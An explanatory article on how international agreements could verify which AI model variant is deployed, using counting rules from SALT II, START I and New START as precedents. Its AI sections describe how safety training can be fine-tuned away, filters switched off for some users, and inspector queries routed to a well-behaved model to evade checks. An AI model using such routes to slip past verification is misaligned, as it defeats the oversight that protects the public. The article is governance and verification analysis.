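# Verifying which AI model variant is deployed: lessons from arms control counting rules

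## What does it mean to verify which AI model variant is deployed?

Verifying which AI model variant is deployed means establishing that the model answering requests on some set of computers is the one its operator has declared, with the declared safety measures. The question comes up wherever a rule treats two versions of a model differently. A company or a state may offer one version to the public and keep a less restricted version for a few trusted users. The two can look the same from outside because they can run on the same chips in the same building, use the same interface, and give much the same answers to most questions.

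Arms control negotiators faced this problem decades ago. A bomber may carry nuclear or conventional weapons, and a missile may carry one warhead or several under the same nose cone. An agreement limits only one of two objects that look alike, and only the owner knows which is which. The strategic arms treaties between Washington and Moscow handled much of this with counting rules, which fix how much an item adds to a limit, whatever it carries. An AI agreement would start from the same gap in knowledge, and the item would be easier to change. An AI model can be swapped by loading a different file, whereas refitting a bomber takes a hangar and a crew.

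### One base model, many variants

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, consists mostly of numbers called weights. A training program starts with random weights and adjusts them until the model predicts text well, which takes months on thousands of chips for the largest models. Running the finished model is called inference. The chips use the weights and the user's text to compute a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Inference doesn't change the weights, so a model with a million users is one file copied onto many servers.

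Developers usually make variants from the trained weights, the base model, rather than repeat that long training run. One way is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on a much smaller set of examples. It costs a small fraction of the original run and may shift the weights only slightly, yet it can change the model's behaviour a great deal. Safety training is mostly fine-tuning that rewards the model for declining requests such as writing attack code or explaining how to culture a pathogen. Much of the underlying knowledge stays in the weights, so more fine-tuning can make it accessible again.

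Quantisation saves money by storing each weight at lower precision. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with 100 billion weights from 200 gigabytes to about 50, so it fits on fewer chips. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number, so rounding alters nearly every weight, though the answers usually stay close to the original's.

External filters are separate programs, often small AI models called classifiers, that read a request or a draft answer and can block it or send it elsewhere. They are not part of the model's weights, so an operator can turn them off for one customer and leave them on for another without changing the model.

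Commercial products already loosen safeguards in both ways. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which has different weights from GPT-5.4 because the company fine-tuned it to refuse less in legitimate security work. OpenAI offered it to vetted security firms, organisations and researchers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a single underlying model under two names. The public gets Fable 5, whose safeguards pass queries on some topics to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic estimated that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers gets Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. The two products cost the same, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2, and organisations working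 in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the Mythos version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

A verifier comparing weight files could distinguish GPT-5.4 from GPT-5.4-Cyber, but not Fable from Mythos, which have the same weights but different filters. The definition of "variant" therefore has to cover filters as well as weights, or verifiers would miss a large part of the problem.

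Users' impressions are no more reliable. When Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026 after an export ban, many users were convinced that it had become less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmarking group took only a day to find that the weights were the same and a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. With the next release, Anthropic itself published how much the safeguards lowered performance. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cyber filters had interfered with tasks that had no cyber content. In both cases, the safeguards changed the answers but not the weights. Conversely, a developer can change the weights by light fine-tuning, and the model may still give its usual answers to nearly everything except the requests the developer meant to unlock.

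### A hypothetical agreement

Suppose two states fear that each other's least restricted models could carry out large cyberattacks. They agree to cap the number of servers on which each state runs reduced-safeguard variants, meaning variants whose safety training or filters someone has weakened or removed, with or without permission. They leave variants with intact safety training and filters uncapped, because businesses and hospitals depend on them and neither government would ration them. A total ban on reduced-safeguard variants would not work, because cyber defenders need a model that will analyze malicious code without refusing.

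One of the two states, the owner, has a base model and three variants of it. The other state is the inspector.

| Label | What it is | Position under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| B | The base model, before any safety training | Stays in storage; anyone who served it as it is would be serving a model with no safeguards |
| S | B after safety training, served behind filters | Unlimited |
| Q | S in quantised form, behind the same filters, to save on chips | Unlimited, provided the safeguards survive the rounding |
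| R | A variant fine-tuned to refuse less, served without the cyber filters to vetted defenders | Every server that runs it counts |

Variants S, Q and R run on the same kind of server behind the same interface. The owner gives the inspector a list of which servers run which variant, and the inspector has to decide whether to believe it.

Q is probably the most troublesome entry in the table. Almost all of its weights differ from those of S, while R, after light fine-tuning, may differ from S by less than Q does. A test strict enough to catch R could therefore wrongly flag Q, and loosening the test to pass Q could let R through. The agreement also has to cover the case where the owner leaves the weights of S unchanged but switches off the filters for one group of users. By the definition above, this is a reduced-safeguard variant, even though its weight file is identical to that of S.

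### Three claims the inspector might want confirmed

The statement "The servers are running S" combines several claims, and an owner can satisfy some of them while violating others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into subgoals, each a claim that one party (the Prover) makes and another (the Verifier) checks. For model variants, the subgoals reduce to three claims.

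The *origin claim* is that these outputs came from the declared variant, the exact model the owner says it is running. If the owner declares S but secretly serves Q because Q is cheaper, the origin claim is false even though the owner has not exceeded the cap. If the owner serves R as S, the claim is false and the owner may also have exceeded the cap. To check the origin claim, the inspector needs something to compare against, usually a trusted copy of the declared variant, called a reference copy.

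The *safeguard claim* is that the declared variant has the protections the agreement requires. It can be false even when the owner is honest about which file is running. S might have safety training that a cleverly worded request defeats, or filters that miss half of what they should catch. If the inspector gets a server labelled S to produce working attack code, that could be because the "safeguards were fine-tuned away, or because the intended safeguards fall short", in the words of Baker and colleagues. The output alone does not show which. A diplomat would care a lot about the difference, since the first is cheating and the second is poor engineering.

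The safeguard claim also depends on evaluations, which test what a model can and will do. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged the science of evaluation to be in its early stages. They warned that inspectors might be unable to assess many important properties even if they were sure they had the right model.

The *completeness claim* is that no other variant is running anywhere. It covers everything the owner possesses, and even perfect tests on the listed servers would not reveal R running in an unlisted building. Baker and colleagues therefore require the inspector to account for all the computing done in known data centres and to rule out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips. They put limited trust in checks on public AI products, because such checks miss deployments that the public never sees,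 and an operator might recognise the inspector's questions and route them to a well-behaved model.

An owner who wants to cheat on one of the three claims will choose the one where the risk of getting caught is lowest, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the smallest of the separate chances, as Baker and colleagues point out. If the inspector would catch a false origin claim 95% of the time, a false safeguard claim 80% of the time and a hidden server hall 20% of the time, the overall chance of detection is about 20%. They add that this rule of thumb does not account for an owner who spreads small violations across several claims.

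The completeness claim is even harder to verify when a deployment is small. The methods that Baker and colleagues survey are for large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. R is for a limited set of vetted users, so it may run on far fewer. A hundred undeclared servers with eight chips each, a common design, would hold 800 chips, which is below that threshold. Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model might do serious harm even when run on only a few chips. Of the six layers of verification they describe, they think only two might work for small deployments: security features inside the chips, and devices that intercept the traffic between chips. A small deployment could fall within the margin of error of power meters and similar sensors. Verifying a cap on servers running R would therefore require finer resolution than most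 of the proposed tools are meant to provide.

### Proposals that would need these checks

Nobody seems to have proposed exactly the cap described above, but several published proposals would also need an inspector to tell S from R. The most common is evaluation before deployment, under which a state or company may release a powerful model widely only after tests show that its risks are manageable. Baker and colleagues use this as their leading example. The rule doesn't work if the operator can test S and then release something else. Scher and Thiergart, who consider countries evaluating each other's models, list "ensuring the correct model is evaluated" among the main difficulties. They suggest running the model inside protected hardware and confirming that its code and weights are the same during the evaluation as in deployment.

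A related rule is that certain servers may run only approved models. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, amodo, a hardware engineering firm building a pilot verification system, gives the example of a claim that the model on a given set of machines, such as those doing a company's internal AI research, is a specific model that has passed certain evaluations. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, argues for tamper-evident records that show which model ran, which tools it used and what it did, and that outsiders can check without learning the weights.

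Baker and colleagues also list agreements to share access to a model across borders. The likely fraud in these agreements is the opposite. A state promised S would worry about getting a cheaper, weaker substitute, and it would need the origin claim confirmed even if no one questioned the safeguards.

Opinions on whether verification is ready to use have shifted slightly. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research before use. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) thought that states could verify compliance with rules on AI development and deployment in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, examine how to turn broad goals into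 concrete, checkable claims and say that the available mechanisms vary in maturity.

### Where international agreements stand

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement limits which model variants a state may run or gives other states the right to check. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that ratify it, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no such limits.

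At their Washington summit in September, US President Trump and Chinese President Xi set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) gives both governments' wording. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the summit produced no binding AI agreement. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This exchange is the step most relevant to verifying deployed models, because a test before release is of little use unless someone can tell whether the tested model is the one deployed.

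Demand for something firmer comes mostly from outside government. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, has since recommended using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

The leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, did not go that far. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards that both presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that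 uses AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how that would work. The understanding concerns who gives the order, so both states could fully honour it while running whatever variants they liked. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

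## How did strategic arms treaties count weapons they could not see inside?

In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's launchers and aircraft, much as the inspector in the hypothetical agreement can count servers. Satellite photographs showed missile silos, which took months to build, as well as missile submarines in port and bombers on runways, but they did not show the weapons inside.

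Lowenthal (1982), in *The START Proposal*, a briefing for the US Congress, wrote that physical inspection was the only sure way to learn how many warheads a missile carried once it was in its launcher. He thought Moscow would probably refuse inspections and Washington might too. A single inspection would also have been of limited use, since crews could add warheads after the inspectors left. SALT I, the 1972 agreement, had limited launchers rather than missiles or warheads, partly because launchers were what each side could monitor.

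Launcher counts became much less informative once both sides had missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs. A reentry vehicle is the cone-shaped shell that protects one warhead as it falls through the atmosphere. A missile with MIRVs can carry several and send each to a different target, so a single silo might hold one warhead or ten.

The two sides could, however, watch each other's flight tests. In a test, the top stage of a MIRVed missile, called the bus, steers towards one aim point after another and releases a reentry vehicle at each. Radar and other sensors could track this even when the missile never left Soviet territory. Negotiators called these sensors and the satellites "national technical means", meaning a state's own remote monitoring systems. US Defense Secretary Harold Brown told the Senate that a weapon needs 20 to 30 tests before its owner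 can rely on it. The counting rules therefore relied on what a type of missile could do, which was hard to hide even though the load of any one missile was easy to hide.

### SALT II: one test counts for the whole type

SALT II (the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, 1979) limited each side to 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250. Within that limit, each side could have a combined total of 1,320 launchers of MIRVed missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles, and no more than 820 launchers of land-based MIRVed missiles. The United States cared most about the 820 limit because it considered land-based MIRVed missiles the most likely to upset the strategic balance.

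SALT II counted launchers and missiles by type. If either side had "developed and tested" a launcher for MIRVed missiles, then "all launchers of that type" counted as MIRV launchers, whatever was inside them. A missile type counted as MIRVed after one flight test with two or more independently aimed reentry vehicles, even if its owner had also tested it with only one. Americans shortened this to "once MIRVed, all MIRVed". The rule applied to three Soviet missiles, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, which had flown in both forms. The US Senate never approved SALT II, but later negotiators kept much of this approach.

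The rule was hard to apply to two missile fields in Soviet Ukraine, at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, sent to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in 1976, describes the problem. The fields had 180 launchers, all of the kind that American analysts associated with the MIRVed SS-19. Intelligence indicated that some held SS-19s and others the older SS-11, which had no MIRVs, but there was "no hard evidence on the mix". Soviet negotiators said that most of the 180 held missiles without MIRVs. They would count every SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 launcher elsewhere, but wanted these two fields treated as a special case.

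President Jimmy Carter raised the matter with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in September 1977. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Gromyko called the problem "artificially contrived" and insisted that American monitoring could identify MIRV launchers by their visible features. He then agreed to count all the launchers in both fields towards the 820. He called the decision painful and linked it to Carter's assurance that there would be no separate limit within the 820 on heavy missiles with MIRVs. The final treaty names both places.

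Under this concession, those 180 launchers took up 22% of the Soviet allowance for land-based MIRVs. If Moscow had told the truth about the mix, more than 90 of them held single-warhead missiles but counted as MIRVed. A type rule over-counts on purpose. Secretly swapping an SS-11 for an SS-19 at Derazhnya would have gained the Soviet Union nothing under the limit, because the launcher already counted as MIRVed. The drawback is that an owner who really did keep single-warhead missiles in those silos lost part of its MIRV allowance.

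Because the rule depended on what the other side saw in tests, a state might try to hide a missile's abilities by testing it below its full capacity. Senator John Glenn raised this with Secretary of State Cyrus Vance at a closed hearing, later published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978). Glenn said a missile might release four or five reentry vehicles in a test while its dispenser had room for 50 or 75. Vance answered that anyone using an untested system would be taking a terrible risk. Carter told Gromyko that a state could also test a new missile and afterwards fit it with MIRVs already proven on an older one.

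SALT II partly closed both routes. It set a maximum number of reentry vehicles for each existing MIRVed missile, such as seven for the American Minuteman III and ten for the Soviet SS-18. The same maximum applied to the number of release manoeuvres the bus could make in a test, whether or not the bus released anything. The treaty also allowed each side only one new type of land-based missile.

SALT II still capped launchers, not total warheads. In 1982 Ronald Reagan proposed a limit of 5,000 missile warheads, with at most 2,500 on land-based missiles. Lowenthal calculated the effect of counting each missile at its tested maximum. The United States had 550 Minuteman IIIs with three warheads each, or 1,650 warheads. Counted at their tested maximum of seven each, they would total 3,850 and exceed the land-based limit by themselves. Lowenthal also thought that counting every missile as full would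 perversely encourage each side to load its missiles fully.

### START I: an agreed number for each type

START I, formally the *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1991), limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, of which no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. It used an attribution rule, which assigns a fixed number of warheads to every missile or bomber of a given type. To get a total, each side multiplied the number of deployed missiles of each type by that type's figure in an agreed database. A launcher still counted as holding a missile when the missile was away for maintenance.

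The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) explains that the number of warheads attributed to a missile was, in most cases, the largest number its owner had tested it with. Neither side could test or deploy a missile with more warheads than its attributed number, so a missile might carry fewer warheads than the count but could not lawfully carry more.

For new missile types, the drafters went further than SALT II in addressing Glenn's worry. A new type counted as carrying the largest number of warheads it had been tested with, subject to a minimum based on how much it could lift. The US government's commentary on START I, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, gives the example of a new missile with a throw-weight (roughly its payload) of 1,100 kilograms, whose lightest tested reentry vehicle weighs 100 kilograms. Forty percent of the throw-weight is 440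 kilograms, enough for 4.4 reentry vehicles, which rounds down to four. The missile would therefore count as at least four warheads even if its owner had tested it with only one. Modern designs use about half their throw-weight for reentry vehicles, but the Soviet side insisted on 40% because some of its designs were less efficient.

The number of warheads attributed to a missile could also fall. The two governments first attributed seven to the Soviet SS-N-18, a submarine missile. In late 1990 Moscow said that it had cut every SS-N-18 to three warheads and destroyed the platforms that held seven, and START I lists the missile at three. Each side could lower its total by up to 1,250 warheads this way. For larger cuts to a missile, the owner had to destroy the old platform and install a new one, which made it harder to put the warheads back.

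Bombers raised the same difficulty as silos. At the 1977 hearing, Glenn asked how anyone would know which Soviet bombers could carry long-range cruise missiles, since they "look the same as any other", and whether the count would include every plane of the type. Vance's answer is missing from the published transcript. Under START I, once one bomber of a type had long-range nuclear cruise missiles, all bombers of that type counted as having them, except those the other side could tell apart. The warhead numbers assigned to bombers, though, were much more generous than those assigned to missiles.

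| Heavy bomber | Warheads attributed to each | Most long-range nuclear cruise missiles it could carry |
|---|---|---|
| US, with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, up to 150 aircraft | 10 | 20 |
| Soviet, with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, up to 180 aircraft | 8 | 16 |
| Either side's, with other nuclear weapons only | 1 | None |

Beyond the first 150 or 180 aircraft, each cruise-missile bomber counted as carrying the largest number of missiles that any bomber of its type and variant was equipped to carry. The bombers in the last row each counted as one warhead, although they could carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles each, according to the Congressional Research Service.

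The attributed number was usually at or above the real load for ballistic missiles, but well below it for bombers. According to the official commentary, if every aircraft under the two thresholds carried its full allowance, 1,500 American and 1,440 Soviet cruise missiles would go uncounted, about a quarter of each side's 6,000-warhead limit.

The argument for favouring bombers was older than START I. In the Soviet *Record of Conversation between Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko and President Carter* (1977), Carter says that cruise missiles could not serve a first strike because they are slow and easy to spot in flight. A ballistic missile might destroy the other side's weapons before they could leave the ground, which gives both governments a reason to shoot early in a crisis. START I's discount let a government have more weapons within the limit by putting them on bombers, which encouraged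 both sides to shift towards the slower weapons.

### New START: direct counts for missiles, one for each bomber

The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which came between START I and its successor, had no shared counting rules. It limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads but let each decide what "deployed" meant. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States counted the weapons stored near its bombers, while Russia counted no bomber weapons because none were on board.

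New START, signed in 2010 and in force until February 2026, restored common rules. It allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 warheads. For ballistic missiles, the treaty dropped attribution and counted the reentry vehicles actually on each missile. This was possible because inspectors could now pick a missile at random and check it against the declared number. The Arms Control Association preferred this to a type-attribution rule, which would have over-counted American submarine warheads because the US Navy loaded different numbers on its Trident missiles. Under a direct count, a government that removed warheads got credit for each one.

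Each deployed nuclear bomber, by contrast, counted as one warhead. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* gives two reasons. Neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers day to day, so counting the weapons on board would have given zero, even though the bombers could still deliver weapons stored on or near their bases. Bombers also "are not fast-flying, first-strike weapons", so the two governments could treat them as stabilising.

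Negotiators needed a fixed number of warheads per bomber because the bomb bays were empty, but that does not explain why they set the number at one. Attributing ten warheads to each bomber would have required no more inspection. The case for such a low number had to rest on stability, the same argument Carter had made in 1977.

In the official commentaries on both treaties, a "warhead" is a unit for counting towards a limit, and a "reentry vehicle" is the physical object. So under New START, a reentry vehicle with a conventional explosive counted as a warhead, and so did a parked nuclear bomber with nothing on board, but a nuclear cruise missile in a bunker beside the runway did not.

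An American B-52H carrying 20 nuclear cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads under START I if it was among the first 150 such bombers, and as 20 if it was beyond them. Under New START, the same aircraft with the same missiles counted as one warhead. A force of 50 of these bombers would carry 1,000 cruise missiles but count as 500 warheads under START I and 50 under New START. Under both treaties, each bomber also counted toward a separate limit on missiles and bombers, so neither side could add aircraft indefinitely.

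### The dispute over uncounted bomber weapons

Both supporters and opponents of New START criticised the bomber rule. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that favours nuclear reductions, called it a "fake" counting rule that freed up many warhead spaces under the limit. *An Independent Assessment of New START* (2010), a Heritage Foundation report by sceptics of the treaty, argued that the rule would let Russia lawfully deploy hundreds more warheads than the 1,550 limit. It cited a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that Russia could keep 2,100.

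The arithmetic supports them on what the treaty legally allowed. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement*, another critical commentary, put the American nuclear bomber force at 44 B-52s and 16 B-2s. At RIA Novosti's figure of 12 to 24 weapons per bomber, those 60 aircraft could carry 720 to 1,440 weapons but would count as 60. The uncounted weapons would equal 43% to 89% of the whole limit. The gap under START I's discount was about a quarter, so the problem grew as the permitted total shrank.

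Defenders of the treaty disagreed about what should be counted. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, pointed out that if "deployed" means loaded and ready, the rule overstated both forces, because no weapons were actually on bombers. It accepted that the rule undercounted if weapons stored at active bomber bases were included. Satellites could count the aircraft but not those weapons. In a New York Times report carried by The Hindu (2010), Obama administration officials repeated the stability argument and called the rule an improvement on the Moscow Treaty. According to the same report, arms control experts who thought the cuts were shallow still backed New START because it extended verification.

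The first figures exchanged under the treaty suggest that the rule undercounted US bomber weapons by far less than it could have. The Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* calculates that about 144 US bombers counted as one warhead each, and estimates that 300 nuclear weapons or fewer were actually at the bomber bases. The undercount was therefore roughly 150, rather than the many hundreds that full loading would have produced. More than half of the 144 were "phantom" bombers, which had no nuclear mission but still had some equipment that made them count, so the rule overcounted these aircraft while undercounting the ones that might carry nuclear weapons.

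Those figures describe what one government chose to do, and the Heritage group worried more about what the other might choose later. START I had capped the cruise missiles on each bomber at 20 for the United States and 16 for the Soviet Union, which put a known limit on the discount. New START had no such cap. The group even imagined an aircraft carrying ballistic missiles with several warheads each, which would still count as one warhead although its weapons were no longer slow. Its more ordinary worry was a new heavy bomber that Russia had already announced. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation was reassured by 15 years of START I, which had taught Americans a good deal about what Russian bombers could carry, but that experience came from existing aircraft.

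## How did treaties tell two versions of the same system apart?

Counting a whole type by its most capable version is unfair to an owner who has two versions, such as B-52s with long-range cruise missiles and B-52s with only bombs. The treaties therefore exempted an aircraft from the count if the other side could see a feature showing that the aircraft couldn't do the job the treaty limited.

The exception put the burden of proof on the owner. An aircraft with no visible difference counted, and the other side never had to show that it carried anything.

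### SALT II's exception for bombers

SALT II named four existing heavy bombers: the American B-52 and B-1, and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev, which Americans called the Bear and the Bison. It also covered future bombers of similar ability, and any bomber type equipped for long-range cruise missiles or air-launched ballistic missiles. The treaty defined a bomber as an aeroplane of a type originally built to carry bombs or missiles, so a tanker of one of these types counted as a heavy bomber even if it was used only to refuel other aircraft.

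The exceptions are in the Fourth Agreed Statement, one of the interpretive notes that Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed with the treaty. The statement begins by confirming the type rule, under which every bomber of a listed type is a heavy bomber.

Paragraph (a) then removed an aircraft from the heavy bomber category if it had "functionally related observable differences" which indicated that it could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. Such an aircraft no longer counted toward the treaty's overall limit of 2,250 launchers and bombers.

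Paragraph (b) covers bombers of a type equipped for cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres. These bombers counted towards the tighter limit of 1,320. The paragraph applies the same test to the mission of carrying such missiles, but sets a lower standard for the four existing types of heavy bomber. A B-52 without cruise missiles needed only "externally observable differences" from a B-52 that had them. Paragraph (c) repeats the test and the lower standard for air-launched ballistic missiles.

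SALT II defined a functionally related observable difference as a visible feature that indicates whether an aeroplane can perform the mission in question. Each side had to be able to verify the feature by national technical means, because the treaty gave neither side a right to inspect the other's aircraft in person. An externally observable difference only has to let an observer sort aircraft into two groups, and does not have to show what the aircraft in either group can do.

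The treaty gives no reason for the concession, but the stakes were lower. A B-52 exempted under paragraph (b) still counted as a heavy bomber within the 2,250, so a mistake would have affected only the 1,320 limit. The concession also applied only to the four existing bomber types, and any later design would have needed a functional difference.

SALT II relied on outward appearance for other weapons too. If either side built or converted a missile launcher after the treaty took effect, the launcher's external design had to show whether it was for MIRVed missiles, which would have prevented another Derazhnya. A short-range cruise missile was exempt from the 600-kilometre type rule if it looked different from the long-range ones. Unarmed pilotless aircraft could be exempt from the cruise missile rules in the same way, but the treaty also banned both sides from converting them into long-range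 cruise missiles, or the reverse.

### Tankers, submarine hunters and strakelets

The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev aircraft that it used as tankers. Under the type rule they counted as heavy bombers and would have taken up 1.4% of the 2,250 limit. Moscow promised to give all 31 aircraft functionally related differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force, but the treaty never entered into force. The differences had to show that the aircraft could not perform a heavy bomber's mission, but the Soviet Union could choose how to modify them.

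The two governments treated the Tupolev-142, a submarine-hunting naval relative of the Tupolev-95, differently. They simply agreed in the text that in its current configuration it was a different type from the heavy bombers, and that the Fourth Agreed Statement did not apply to it. This was a political settlement that no observer could have worked out by looking at the plane. A visible proof would probably have been hard to arrange, because a submarine hunter carries weapons and can't easily show that it is unable to drop them. Moscow could improve the aircraft as an anti-submarine system, but the exemption set no precedent for any other aircraft.

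The United States used a merely external difference to tell its B-52Gs apart. GAO's *Opportunities to Reduce the Cost of Some B-52 Modifications* (1982), a letter from Congress's audit office to the defence secretary, describes the Air Force's plans to put cruise missiles on 105 B-52Gs and all 96 of the newer B-52Hs. Another 67 B-52Gs would go on carrying other weapons. Without a recognised difference, those 67 would have counted as cruise missile carriers and used up 5% of the 1,320 limit. The United States chose to mark the converted B-52Gs with "strakelets", small fairings where the front of the wing meets the fuselage.

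On the B-52G, the strakelets also housed larger air inlets that cooled the aircraft's systems, including those that supported the cruise missiles. Air Force engineers confirmed that the B-52H didn't need the extra cooling, so its strakelets would have served only as a mark. The Air Force still planned to spend $35 million fitting them to all 96 B-52Hs, or about $365,000 per aircraft. GAO objected that the B-52H already looked different because of its larger turbofan engines, and that Soviet negotiators had recognised this in the talks before SALT II. It suggested that a cheaper special marking might do if the aircraft needed a mark at all. According to AirVectors, an aviation history site, the Air Force eventually put cruise missiles on 98 B-52Gs and never fitted strakelets to the B-52Hs.

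The auditors were right about the law. If the treaty requires only a visible difference, an engine or a painted mark satisfies it as well as a fairing does. But a B-52G counted toward the lower limit only if it had strakelets, so an owner who wanted to hide a cruise missile carrier would have left these fairings off, perhaps with some loss of cooling. The strakelets were therefore much more useful for tracking an honest owner's fleet than for detecting cheating.

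### Type, new type and variant

START I and New START allowed each side to use inspectors as well as satellites, and inspectors need to know exactly what they are looking at. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the US government's commentary, explains 90 defined terms, but "type" is not one of them. Instead, the negotiators listed the existing types of missile, launcher and bomber by name and agreed that the lists were complete on the day of signature. A type stayed on the list until its owner had converted or eliminated every launcher for it. The American list included the Minuteman II and Peacekeeper missiles because some of their silos remained.

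Under New START, a ballistic missile is a "new type" if it differs in at least one listed respect from every type already declared. The test relies mostly on measurements. START I used a longer list with looser thresholds, set out in the US State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, the treaty's annex of definitions.

| Characteristic | Change that made a new type under START I | Change that made a new type under New START |
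|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any | Any |
| Type of propellant in any stage | Any | Any |
| Length of the missile without its front section, or of its first stage | 10% or more | More than 3% |
| Diameter of the first stage | 5% or more | More than 3% |
| Launch weight | 10% or more | Not used |
| Throw-weight | An increase of 21% or more, together with a change of 5% or more in first-stage length | Not used |

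Under START I, the owner could change the length of a 10-metre first stage by just under a metre without creating a new type. New START reduced that margin to 30 centimetres.

The negotiators chose the 3% figure to match the tolerance for measurements during inspections, not to reflect how dangerous a missile was. Inspectors accepted a missile as the declared type if its dimensions were within 3% of the figures in the treaty database, so a missile outside that range had to be a different type. With a 10% threshold, a missile whose first stage was 7% longer than declared would have failed the inspectors' check without qualifying as a new type.

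START I's thresholds were probably higher because, under its attribution rule, an owner could have made a trivial change, declared a new type and been assigned fewer warheads. New START counted warheads directly, so the type label mattered much less.

A "variant" is a smaller division within a type. It is a class that the owner declares and that the other side can distinguish from the rest of the type. The commentary says that an owner may choose to declare a variant when an item does not differ enough to be a new type. So the measurements decide whether a missile is a new type, whereas the owner decides whether to declare a variant. (An AI agreement would need its own threshold between the two, and a tape measure would be no help.)

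For bombers, START I added a level between type and variant. It sorted each type into categories by weapons or purpose: long-range nuclear cruise missiles, other nuclear weapons, non-nuclear weapons, and testing or training. The B-52G and B-52H were variants, and New START's database listed features for telling them apart. A nuclear B-52H and a non-nuclear B-52H belonged to different categories, which affected the count because New START's limits did not cover non-nuclear bombers.

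### What "distinguishable" required

Both treaties use the word "distinguishable" for these divisions and define it almost identically. Items are distinguishable based on "the totality of functional and external differences" that the other side can observe by national technical means or, where those leave doubt, during inspections. In New START, the word applied to variants, to nuclear and non-nuclear bombers of one type, to the launch canisters of different missiles, and to the chassis of mobile launchers before and after elimination.

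The US government's commentary on START I's definitions, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, states that there must be functional differences in all cases, because these "make one item truly different from another". Superficial differences are therefore not enough, however many there are, though the word "totality" might suggest otherwise. The New START commentary omits the sentence containing this requirement, but its next sentence still refers to "such functional differences", so the later drafters may have shortened the passage without meaning to relax the standard.

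The visible difference had to be tied to function because an owner could easily fake a cosmetic one. Suppose an owner paints a white stripe on some of its bombers and declares that striped aircraft carry no nuclear weapons. The stripe shows how the owner has classified an aircraft, but it is no evidence about the bomb bay, since a crew could paint the same stripe on an armed bomber in an afternoon. Now suppose the owner removes the bomb bay doors and closes the opening with a riveted panel. To drop bombs again, the owner would have to cut out the panel, and an inspector would see the opening. The panel that the inspector checks is also what keeps the aircraft from dropping bombs, so the owner can't restore that ability without changing what the inspector sees.

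A functional difference is evidence only about the aircraft's current state, because a workshop might reverse the change. For some weapons, such as the Soviet Backfire bomber and sea-launched cruise missiles, there was no agreed difference to look for.

The important difference is also often hidden. An owner might remove the launching equipment from inside a bomb bay and leave the outside of the aircraft unchanged. According to both commentaries, the owner must then add an external difference. This requirement looks odd given the argument above, because the added difference is only a label.

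The label is useful because inspectors can open only a few aircraft. Without a label, finding an empty bomb bay shows only that one aircraft lacks the equipment. By applying the label, the owner claims that every aircraft carrying it lacks the equipment. Inspectors can test that claim on a small sample, and a single labeled aircraft with the equipment disproves it. The label lets inspectors extend what they find in the sample to aircraft that nobody has opened.

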